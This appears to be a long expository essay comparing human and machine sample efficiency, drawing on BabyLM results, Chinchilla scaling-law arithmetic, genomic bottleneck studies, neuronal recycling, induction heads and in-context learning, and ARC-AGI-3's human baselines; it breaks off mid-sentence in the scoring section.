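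The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 86 percent for models trained on 100 million words and 81 percent for those trained on 10 million, compared with about 90 percent for an individual adult. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Llama models of that size train on trillions of tokens, so most of those tokens add very little for this kind of grammar.

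Lifetime experience and model size matter more for other things. Models still do barely better than chance at some rarer constructions, such as turning statements into questions. Bazin and colleagues point out that children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words.

In 2026 the organisers added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). English grammar scores did not improve much on earlier years. The highest on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75 percent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The best model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), trained on 100 million words, scored 78 percent on BLiMP but only 55 percent on a test of everyday knowledge about the world, where guessing scores 50. When it had to work out which objects were in which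 box after a series of moves, it scored 22 percent, where guessing scores 20. The leading score on the world-knowledge test in September was 59.5 percent, from a model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

These results fit the idea that children learn what words refer to largely from things other than words. A text-only model has to work out what a box is from the words that appear around "box". Adding images to the training data has mostly not helped, although it should if this idea is right. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both text and images beat the organisers' own models that year. In 2025 only one team entered that track, and its model scored 27 on the visual tests against 50 for the organisers' best. A separate workshop paper did report a better method. Because there have been so few attempts, and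 entrants could use only ready-made image data, we can't conclude much about whether seeing the world helps a learner that can also act in it.

Two details make the models look more sample-efficient than they are. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes through the text, so a model may process a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. Also, *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) ranked first in the multilingual track when it was submitted, partly because it used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. Those summaries and translations draw on all the text the larger model was trained on.

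The organisers also found that 100 million words were too few for reliable in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times Patel's estimate of the language a person takes in by adulthood.

### How much data a larger network could save

BabyLM models are tiny compared with a brain. The organisers' main one has about 120 million weights. Perhaps a much larger network could do more with the same words. The usual way to estimate how much more is the Chinchilla law, which researchers at the AI company DeepMind fitted in 2022 to more than 400 training runs:

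$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss in predicting the next token, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for too small a network, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Because these penalties are added, enlarging the network can shrink the second term toward zero but does not change the third.

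Suppose a developer can afford a fixed amount of computation $C$, which is roughly $6ND$. More weights then mean fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best compromise by writing $D$ as $C/6N$ and finding the $N$ at which the loss stops falling. At that point

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size penalty is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty, and the loss in excess of $E$ is

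$$L - E = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now let the network grow without limit, and cut the data to some smaller amount $D'$ until the loss is back where it started. The size penalty has vanished, so the whole excess is $B/D'^{\beta}$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With DeepMind's constants, this is $1.84^{3.51}$, or about 8.5. This calculation is the basis for Patel's statement that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data.

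Those constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the results from a published plot, refitted the formula, and found that DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text and got a third set of constants.

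| Fit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Most data that unlimited size can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times |

Dividing by 7.1 reduces the 250,000-fold gap in words to about 35,000-fold, and the thousandfold gap that includes Patel's count of sensory data to about 140-fold.

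The corrected law also predicts that a network of unlimited size trained on 200 million tokens would do only as well as a network of about 55 million weights trained on 1.4 billion tokens. That smaller network is under half the size of the organisers' main BabyLM model. An adult's command of language is plainly much better than that, so either the law fails at this extreme or people learn in a way it doesn't describe.

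### Applying the law to a brain

A brain is finite, so its size should save somewhat less data than infinite size would. Patel puts the largest current models at around 5 trillion weights. The brain has 150 trillion synapses, so it is 30 times as large if a synapse counts as one weight. Under the corrected law, a 30-fold increase in size cuts the data needed by a factor of about 4.5, starting from a model with the best balance of size and data.

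It is unclear whether a synapse is worth one weight. The LessWrong essay cites a 2021 study in which imitating a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests that one weight per synapse is too low. But nobody tested how many neurons it takes to imitate an artificial unit, and much of a neuron's complexity may not be useful. Byrnes compares the neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically but serves only as a switch. The answer barely affects the argument, though, because the saving can never exceed 7.1 times. Even if each synapse were worth a thousand weights, the saving would be 6.9 times.

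It is unclear whether the law holds for anything like a brain. The Chinchilla runs covered networks with 57 million to 16 billion weights, trained on 245 million to 318 billion tokens, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). A lifetime of words is just below the smallest of those token counts, but the brain has over 9,000 times as many synapses as the largest network had weights, or about 750,000 synapses for each of those words. The runs that the formula fits badly are the ones with the fewest tokens per weight, below 0.4. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of them out of their fit because their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of comparable runs, which they couldn't explain. If the pattern is real, extra size helps even less than the law predicts when data are scarce.

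Other evidence leaves room for size to help more. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that the two-penalty formula often fits much worse than alternatives and has little theoretical support. They instead fit a separate curve for each network size and let its constants change with size. If larger networks also get more out of each token, the penalties don't simply add, and the limit of seven no longer follows. Changing only the formula's exponents won't raise the limit enough, because with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal, they would have to fall from about 0.35 to 0.1 for unlimited size to reduce the tokens needed by a factor of 1,000.

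The limit also assumes that developers balance size and data as the law recommends, but many don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says they often train small models on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on 200 tokens per weight, the same formula gives a saving of about 29 times. This matters less for the largest models. A model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range, has exactly 20 tokens per weight.

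A more basic difficulty is that the law compares learners at equal loss, which measures how well they predict the next word, and people aren't especially good at that. According to the LessWrong essay, language models were already better at it in 2022. A person who has heard 200 million words would do badly on this measure, yet can run a meeting or repair a bicycle. Nobody has a formula for how many samples a network of a given size needs to do those things as well as a person.

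Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. In the formula, this could mean a smaller $B$, the constant that sets how much a lack of data adds to a learner's loss. $B$ would have to be about 46 times smaller for people than for transformers to account for the remaining factor of 35,000. A better learning algorithm could make $B$ that small, but so could prior knowledge or richer experience per word. The Chinchilla runs can't separate these possibilities, because every run trained the same kind of network on the same collection of text.

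## Why people quickly learn tasks that people invented

Sutskever's argument about recent inventions tries to separate better learning from better prior knowledge by looking at skills that nobody could have inherited. In the interview with Patel, it goes roughly like this:

1. People learn mathematics, coding and driving quickly, and what they learn is robust.
2. These skills did not exist until recently, so evolution could not have prepared people for them.
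3. People's speed therefore can't come from inherited knowledge of these skills.
4. The likeliest explanation is that people have a better general way of learning.

Sutskever called this an indication, not a proof. He also gave a reason to doubt the driving example, which he credited to LeCun. He said human eyesight is so good that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. That leaves mathematics and coding as the clearest cases. Patel pointed out that models already outperform the average person at both, and asked about learning instead. Sutskever replied that whatever makes people good at learning is probably "not so much a complicated prior" as something more fundamental.

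He illustrated the difference with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other does well after 100 hours. He and Patel expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first student. He would not say what the better way of learning is. He also said neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make that way of learning harder to copy.

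### How much a genome can hold

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the human genome is too small to hold the results of training by evolution. This is a reply to the common objection that a lifetime can't be compared with a training run because evolution had already trained people's ancestors. DNA has four letters, so each of the genome's 3 billion positions holds 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. The essay's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte per letter. A model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much. The genome also has to hold the instructions for building the rest of the body, not only the brain.

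Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, does a similar calculation for the brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Naming the neuron at the end of one connection takes about 37 bits, because $2^{37}$ is about 137 billion. Listing every connection this way would take $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Zador thinks that animals inherit a great deal through rules for wiring a brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

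Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability a short set of rules can encode. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, alternating this with training a much smaller network to reproduce those weights. Given the labels of any two units, the small network output the strength of the connection between them. They then used the small network to build a new copy of the large one, which recognised 94 percent of new digits before any training, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained network. The small network was 322 times smaller than the large one. When it was 1,038 times smaller, the copy recognised 79 percent. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a small generating network can produce wiring that works as well as directly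 trained wiring.

These ratios are far below 600,000, so the experiments don't show that a genome could encode a brain's worth of skills. A limit that matters more to Sutskever's argument is that inherited skills did not always speed up later learning. On a harder set of photographs, the copy started at 76 percent but then improved no faster than an ordinary network trained to the same level. A network that started with digit-recognition skills learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from nothing. Passing on only the first two layers of a network trained on photographs did help another network learn to read house numbers. General visual features helped with a new task, but knowledge of particular categories did not.

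Inherited skill at an ancestor's tasks would therefore help little with algebra, as Sutskever argues, but inherited assumptions might help much more. In the card-sorting example, a learner that knew the rule was some combination of features needed 500 examples instead of 14.5 million, and that knowledge fits in one sentence. The genome is too small to hold encyclopaedic knowledge but has plenty of room for assumptions like this one. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* makes a similar point about language. Genes do not vary with the language a child grows up speaking, so people more likely inherit an ability to learn languages than knowledge of a particular one.

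### Reward functions from evolution

Evolution may also have supplied the signals that guide what a brain learns. Engineers usually train a language model with one simple loss, its error in predicting the next token. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, tells Patel he suspects that evolution built many specialised losses and rewards, which switch on in different brain areas at different ages and so give a child a curriculum. Patel adds that a reward function may need only a line of code, so a thousand of them would easily fit in a genome.

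Marblestone relies on a theory by Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and a part that steers, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part has simple senses and can make someone flinch when a small dark thing scuttles toward them. Another area, such as the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing. The cortex has learned what spiders are, so the word "spider" eventually triggers the prediction too. The genome can thus attach an old reaction to a concept it doesn't contain.

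The same mechanism could attach an inherited desire for approval to something as recent as an algebra test. Marblestone's example is the embarrassment he would feel if LeCun heard him misdescribe a theory on a podcast. Evolution could have given people the capacity for embarrassment and a way of learning when to feel it, including in situations as new as a podcast.

A learner with good internal signals also depends less on external feedback. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks a learner driver has a similar sense, and that it works remarkably well. The driver notices a bad turn at once.

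Marblestone presents all this as a hunch, and the evidence for it is indirect. Maps of the mouse brain show many more cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if the genome specifies innate circuits in detail and leaves the cortex to learn. But the maps don't show how many samples this arrangement saves. Miller doubts that rewards explain much of the gap in driving and puts more weight on prior experience and the design of roads. A convincing test would be to give a network such rewards and see whether it learns algebra from as few problems as a student does.

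If Marblestone is right, evolution explains why people learn quickly, and people also have better learning algorithms than machines do. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that an engineer writes to train a network, and a lifetime to the training run. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as a slow process that designs faster learning algorithms for use within a lifetime. Algebra is too recent for people to have evolved knowledge of it, but they could have inherited a method of learning that also works on algebra.

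### Old abilities in new skills

A new skill can depend on old abilities. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen call this reuse neuronal recycling. *A cultural side effect* explains that a cultural invention has to fit a "neuronal niche", a set of existing circuits that already do something close to what it requires and can still change enough to support it.

Reading is a main example of a task that people invented. Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* reports that written words activate nearly the same small area, low on the left side of the brain, in all good readers, whatever writing system they use. A patient with epilepsy lost the ability to read after surgeons removed this area. Slides from the Collège de France present this consistency as a paradox, since evolution has not had time to adapt the brain to writing.

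Evidence from monkeys suggests what the area did before people learned to read. In *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, researchers recorded neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys that had no training with letters. A simple formula that added up the neurons' responses could distinguish words from other strings of letters about as well as trained baboons can. The neurons already carried the information, and only the formula had to be trained. If the same is true of people, a child learning to read does not have to learn to tell complex shapes apart.

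In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during the first year of school. Within months, an area that responded to words appeared in tissue that had responded weakly to pictures of tools. The tissue kept its earlier preference while gaining a stronger one for words. This complicates the theory's original claim, described in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, that words compete with older categories, such as faces, for the same territory. *The reading brain* also notes that people don't lose the older abilities when they learn to read.

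Learning to code, one of Sutskever's two clean cases, also seems to reuse existing abilities. In *Computer Programming Instruction Rapidly “Recycles” Logical Algorithm Representations in Fronto-Parietal Reasoning Systems* (2025), Liu and Bedny scanned 22 people who had never programmed, before and after an introductory Python course. Before the course, brain areas used for reasoning already responded differently to plain-English descriptions of two kinds of procedure, repeating a step and choosing between steps. After the course, the same areas also responded differently to the two kinds of procedure in Python code. In OneNeuro's *Researchers watched students’ brains as they learned to program* (2025), Bedny said that by the time you reach college, "your brain already has the neural foundations for programming." The students may have been learning mainly a notation for ideas they already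 had.

Expert programmers use much the same brain areas. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, found that programmers with an average of 11 years' experience read code with a network that they also use for formal logic. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* found that code strongly activated a general system for mathematics, logic and problem-solving, but activated the areas that process language weakly or not at all.

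This evidence weakens Sutskever's argument more for reading than for coding. Recognising shapes is a specific, evolutionarily old ability, and it is partly luck that it helps people read. A brain system that handles mathematics, logic and any other hard problem is much closer to the general learning ability that Sutskever has in mind. Brain scans also do not show how many samples people need to learn a skill, only where the brain processes it.

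The theory can also explain too much. A referee for *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* asked for an example of an invention that does not rely on recycling. The reply was that there can't be one, because every invention goes beyond what people inherit and so must use brain areas that evolved for something else. If so, recycling alone can't explain why people learn some inventions quickly and others slowly. The theory's more useful prediction is that people everywhere will learn a given invention in similar ways and with similar brain areas.

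### The years of schooling behind a quick learner

People have already had preparation when they start algebra or Python. A child who has an hour of mathematics on each of 180 school days a year for 12 years receives 2,160 hours of teaching. At ten problems an hour, that is about 22,000 problems, not counting homework. The programming students had also finished school, and had probably been following written instructions for over a decade. An American course that meets for three hours a week takes about 135 hours in a semester, including homework.

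People learn invented tasks less reliably than Sutskever's argument suggests. In the OECD's 2022 PISA tests, about 31 percent of 15-year-olds in member countries scored below the basic level in mathematics, which includes tasks such as converting a price into another currency. Most adults in the Sudoku experiment failed to master the technique, including all those who reported taking neither algebra nor geometry in high school. People may therefore learn new abstract tasks quickly partly because of school, or because of whatever makes them do well there.

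Even when years of school are counted, a person practices on far fewer problems than a model does. At the low end of the figures in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a model makes 100 attempts at each of a million tasks, or 100 million attempts in total. That is about 4,500 times the student's 22,000 problems. But a person who picks up a programming language in a few weeks has already had many thousands of hours of preparation.

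### Inventions that change to suit people

A skill that evolution never prepared people for may still suit them very well, because people invented it. Writers, teachers and engineers keep what others can learn, and simplify or drop what others can't. Roads and mathematical notation are examples. Long division is much easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones.

Writing systems may have adapted to human vision. In 2006, Mark Changizi and colleagues compared the shapes in about a hundred writing systems with the outlines of objects in natural scenes, and found that the ways lines meet and cross occurred with similar frequency in both. If scribes gradually settled on shapes that the visual system already handles well, a child learning to read benefits from thousands of years of other people's adjustments. *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* suggests that charts, too, may look the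 way they do because their form suits operations the brain already performs.

Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith observed this kind of adjustment in a laboratory in 2008. They invented random names for 27 moving pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. One person studied the names of about half the pictures and then named all 27. The next person learned from those answers, mistakes included, and so on for ten people in a row, none of whom knew that their answers would be passed on.

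The languages became steadily easier to learn, partly because they came to have fewer words, which also made them less useful. By the end, one word might stand for everything that moved sideways. In a second experiment, the researchers prevented this by removing duplicate names before each lesson. The words then developed parts with their own meanings. In one language, the beginning of a word gave the colour and the ending gave the motion, so people could correctly name pictures they had never seen. This structure appeared without anyone designing it, because each learner remembered and extended the regular parts better than the irregular ones.

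How fast people learn an invented language or notation depends on both the learners and what they are learning. Suppose inventors produce ten notations that take 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 hours to learn, and schools adopt the easiest. People will then appear to learn notations in 10 hours, although the average for all ten is 55.

This objection explains the gap with machines only if the inventions suit people better than they suit networks. Regular structure helps both. Lukas Galke, Yoav Ram and Limor Raviv reported in 2024 that neural networks, like people, generalised better when they learned more systematic artificial languages. A language that is easier for everyone would speed up both learners without much changing the ratio between their speeds. Features that fit human bodies or senses in particular support the objection better, such as letter shapes that suit the eye, road signs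 at a driver's eye level and the rules of a video game that looks like the everyday world. Hiding such visual cues in a video game slowed players by a factor of about eleven.

### Making up a task on the spot

The most extreme case is a task that someone invents and learns within minutes. For example, a man in a waiting room might decide to bounce a paper ball off the wall into a bin with his left hand. Nobody has trained for exactly this game, but he may well succeed after a few throws. Several features of the situation make that likely.

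Someone who invents a game of throwing a ball into a bin chooses a goal near his present ability. He stands two metres from the bin and uses a ball that he can lift. If he keeps missing, he moves closer. This changes the task to fit the learner, and an experimenter would not allow that in a test. If he drops every game he hasn't learned within 20 throws, the games he keeps will all have taken him 20 throws or fewer, however slowly he learns.

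The person who made the rule also knows from the start what counts as success. A player of an unfamiliar video game may spend most of the first level working out the goal, and a neural network often has to infer it from rare rewards.

Next, he judges his own feedback. He sees that the ball went too far left and fell short, while a network that receives only a score learns that it missed. Suppose he has to find the right aim among ten directions and the right force among ten strengths, which makes 100 combinations. If each throw shows both whether he aimed too far left or right and whether he threw too hard or too softly, he can halve the remaining possibilities for both at once and hit the bin within four throws. A learner that receives only "hit" or "miss" has to try the combinations one by one, and will need about 50 throws on average. (Real throws vary, so both would need more.)

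Finally, his earlier knowledge leaves him few hypotheses to test. He knows that thrown things fall, that a ball bounces off a wall at roughly the angle it hit, and that the colour of the bin doesn't matter. A network that starts with random weights would have to learn all of this.

Guy Davidson and colleagues studied goals of this kind in 2025 by asking people to invent scorable games for one player in a simulated room full of objects such as balls, blocks and bins. People tended to throw the balls and stack the blocks, which suggests that they began with what they knew the objects could do. The researchers wrote each game as a short program that awards points based on a player's actions. They used these programs to build a model that generates new games. Human judges could not tell the model's games from people's when the model's games resembled kinds that people had already made. People's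 inventions therefore seem to come from a small, recognisable part of the range of possible games.

People do not always choose easy goals, though. In a 2020 review of research on play, Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz emphasised how readily children take on needless effort for arbitrary rewards, such as hopping to a destination when they could walk. They suggested that invented problems help children think of new ideas, because a problem limits which ideas are worth considering. A child who decides to cross the room without touching the floor has a reason to consider which cushions will hold still. On this view, a task suits its inventor partly because of the learner's skill in choosing a goal that is hard enough to teach something but still within reach.

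That is a point in Sutskever's favour, because engineers still write most of the tasks and scoring rules that models train on, while people can invent their own. But choosing good tasks is a different skill from learning a given task from few samples, and someone who learns a game they made up is using both.

### Tasks that leave nothing to infer

People lose most of their advantage when a task has no structure to discover. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects into two groups. The objects varied in three features, each with two possible values. People learned fastest when one feature decided the group, and slowest when no simple rule existed and they had to memorise every object.

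An arbitrary list of pairs, such as people and their phone numbers, is even harder to learn. One person's number gives no clue to the next person's, so even a perfect learner needs to see every pair at least once. A simple program can store 100 pairs after one pass through the list, while most people would need many passes. People are less sample-efficient here because of their memory. We would not expect this if people simply had better machine learning for every kind of task. Sutskever could reply that his claim is about understanding and generalisation, since nobody thinks people are better than computers at memorising lists.

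Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Zador cites the no-free-lunch theorem, by which every learning algorithm does badly on some pattern of data. He also argues that the abilities people call general intelligence are themselves a specialised set that matches human capacities. A "general" way of learning can therefore only be one that works well on a broad range of tasks, and the argument depends on whether that range extends beyond tasks that people made or selected.

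### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would need new tasks that no person had designed. A computer could generate short random programs that turn one row of symbols into another, and the researchers would use them all, including those that seemed strange or difficult. Each task would have real structure, because a short program produced it, but no one would have designed it to suit human perception or habits. People and networks would learn from the same examples until they reached a preset level of accuracy. The networks would first practise on many other tasks from the same generator, so that they too had some experience of learning.

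The researchers could then borrow Kirby's method and pass some of the tasks along a chain of people, each learning from the previous person's answers. They would pass others along a chain of networks. To keep the tasks from simply becoming trivial, as the first artificial languages did, they would compare versions whose rules take equally long programs to write. The two explanations predict different results:

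| Source of the tasks | If people have a better general way of learning | If tasks mainly fit the people who shaped them |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | People need far fewer examples | Little difference, or networks need fewer |
| A chain of people | People keep about the same lead | People need far fewer examples |
| A chain of networks | People still lead | Networks need fewer |

Existing tests cover only part of this. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are new to every player, but people designed them, so they can't separate the two explanations. In the experiment with black and white grids, which used simple rules, people were much better at counting squares and worse at spotting diagonals. That suggests different rules suit different learners more than it suggests a general advantage, but the researchers tested only a few hand-picked rules.

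The choice of generator would still matter, because short programs can favour a learner used to counting and repeating, as most adults who have been to school are. Including adults with little schooling would show how much of any human lead came from education. The symbols should also be unfamiliar to everyone, and the researchers should give half of the participants a plain explanation of the kind of rule to expect. If that explanation removed most of the difference between people and networks, much of what looks like faster learning would be knowledge of which rules are worth considering.

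## Learning within the context window without changing weights

A transformer can also learn a new task without changing its weights. Examples placed in its context window, the input it can process at one time, affect what it does next. By late 2026, language models that learned this way were solving unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people.

### How attention uses an example

Suppose the input is "dax red wif blue dax", where each made-up word comes just before the colour it stands for. The next word should be "red". The network's weights don't connect "dax" with a colour, so the network has to get the answer from the input.

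For each word, the network holds a list of numbers, called activations. An attention step uses fixed weights to compute three further lists from each of these. A key describes the information available at that position, a value is the information itself, and a query describes the information that would be useful there. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, and collects values mainly from those that match. Finding the answer takes two attention steps:

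1. In an early layer, each position collects a record of the word just before it. The activations for "red" now include the fact that "dax" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the final "dax" produces a query that matches any position just after an earlier "dax". Only "red" fits.

The second step turns the matches into shares by the formula

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

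where $q$ is the query, $k_i$ is the key at position $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is that position's share. Suppose "red" gets a score of 4 and the other four positions get 0. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, "red" receives 54.6 out of 58.6, or 93 percent, and the others receive 1.7 percent each. The network adds up the values in these proportions, and the result is close enough to "red" for later layers to predict that word. (Real transformers also divide each score by a constant.) If the input had begun with "dax green", the same weights would have produced "green".

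One example is enough here because pretraining has already built the lookup, and the example only supplies its contents. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found such circuits in 2022 and called them induction heads. They form during a short stretch of pretraining in which a model rapidly gets better at using earlier text. BabyLM's 100 million words were too few for this mechanism to form.

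### Is it gradient descent in disguise?

In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can also learn a rule that applies to new cases, which is harder than looking up a word. They showed that the arithmetic can be the same as for a step of gradient descent.

Take the network with one weight that learned to triple numbers from the example 2 → 6. If the weight starts at 0 and the loss is the squared error, one step with learning rate $\eta$ sets it to $2\eta x y$, where $x$ is the example's input and $y$ its output. For a new input $x'$, the network then answers

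$$\hat y = 2\eta\, y\,(x \cdot x')$$

An attention step can compute the right-hand side directly. The match between the example and the new input is $x \cdot x'$, the value is $y$, and $2\eta$ is a constant that pretraining can store in the weights. With $\eta = 0.125$ and a new input of 5, the output is $0.25 \times 6 \times 10 = 15$, which matches the output of a network trained on the example, but no weights have changed. Each additional example adds a term, and further layers can act as further training steps.

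Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on problems like this, using a simplified attention without the exponentials, and found that a single layer learned to give nearly the same answers as one step of gradient descent. It is less clear whether large language models do this. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi objected in 2023 that the small transformers had been trained specifically to learn in context, whereas language models acquire the ability by learning to predict ordinary text. They also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a language model with 7 billion weights. In-context learning depended on the order of the examples in a way that gradient descent did not, and the two methods changed the model's predictions differently.

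Another explanation is that examples mostly tell a model which of the tasks it already knows it should do. Sewon Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely hurt performance on many classification tasks. Models that relied on the examples to learn the rule would have done much worse. But Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that when the labels in the examples were swapped, larger models followed the swapped labels, while smaller ones kept to the usual meanings. So examples can both point a model to a task it knows and teach it a new one, and larger models are better at learning something that contradicts what they knew.

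In-context learning can be fast even if it works by gradient descent. Training takes small steps to protect what the network has already learned, but a computation set up in the activations for one task has nothing else to preserve, so pretraining can give it whatever step size works best.

### Parallels with human rule learning

In a study published in March 2026, Jacques Pesnot Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield trained 530 people and a set of transformers on the same kind of task. Each trial was a sequence of items ending in a query, and the learner had to give the right response. Learners could succeed by working out the rule that linked the items, which would also work for new queries, or by remembering the answers to sequences they had already seen. The researchers varied how diverse the training examples were and how often they repeated.

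People and transformers responded similarly to the examples they were given. Diverse examples encouraged them to use the rule, repeated examples encouraged them to memorise, and a balanced mixture let them do both. This makes sense for any learner with limited capacity, since memorising helps only if the same cases appear again.

Unlike transformers, people did better when the diverse examples came early in training. A possible reason is that someone who has found the rule looks for it from then on, but the experiment doesn't settle this. The parallel between people and transformers also concerns which training leads to which kind of learning, and leaves open how many samples each learner needs.

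Jacob Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Michael Frank studied another long-standing result from psychology. People learn categories defined by a simple rule better when related examples are grouped in blocks, and other categories better when the examples are mixed. Ordinary neural networks learn poorly from blocks because training on the second block overwrites what they learned from the first.

Russin and colleagues found the human pattern in transformers that could learn both from context and by changing their weights. In-context learning did better with blocked practice on rule-like tasks, both in pretrained language models and in small networks trained to learn from context. In-weight learning did better with mixed practice on tasks that had no simple rule. The networks also reproduced a human trade-off between learning quickly and remembering. A network that solves a task from its context makes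 few errors, and because errors drive the weight changes, it stores little of the task in its weights.

Psychologists have often explained such results by proposing that people have two separate learning systems, one for rules and one for gradual habits. The transformer result shows that one network can produce both patterns, but it is weaker evidence about brains, which could produce them by other means.

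In 2025, Alexander Ku, Thomas Griffiths and Stephanie Chan studied what makes models develop in-context learning. They borrowed an idea from evolutionary biology, that stable environments favour genetically fixed traits, while changeable environments with reliable cues favour animals that adapt during their lives. They trained transformers on tasks in which they varied how often the right answer stayed the same from one sequence to the next, and how well the examples in the context predicted it.

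The networks relied more on in-weight learning when answers were stable, with a sharp shift when the answers never changed. Reliable examples strengthened in-context learning, especially when answers were unstable. When there were many categories, the networks relied on context first and on their weights later, but this order could reverse when there were few categories or the task was to predict a number.

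Ordinary text has much of the unstable kind of structure. The name "Anna" refers to different people in different stories, so a model that predicts the next word has to infer who she is from the surrounding text. On this view, pretraining on trillions of tokens is also long practice at learning quickly, and counting samples only from the first example in the context omits that practice.

### ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions

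Most tests of in-context learning give the model its examples, but in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the player has to find them. The test consists of 135 games, made by hand by the foundation's own studio, with no instructions or stated goal. It is based on the definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition proposed by Chollet, who co-founded the foundation.

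On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one of a few actions: up to five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. The game doesn't advance until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". This removes much of the knowledge that helped people in ordinary video games, though players can still use basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and agents.

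The designers also checked that the games differ from one another. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has already discovered. Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for an annual competition.

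### How people set the baseline

Members of the public in San Francisco played the games in 90-minute sessions. They played each game only once, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

For each level, ARC Prize's human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If four people finished, the baseline is the third-lowest count. An earlier version used the second-lowest count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, since in some levels an early guess determined whether the shortest route was still available.

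A model's score on a level compares the baseline $h$ with the number of actions $a$ that the model took:

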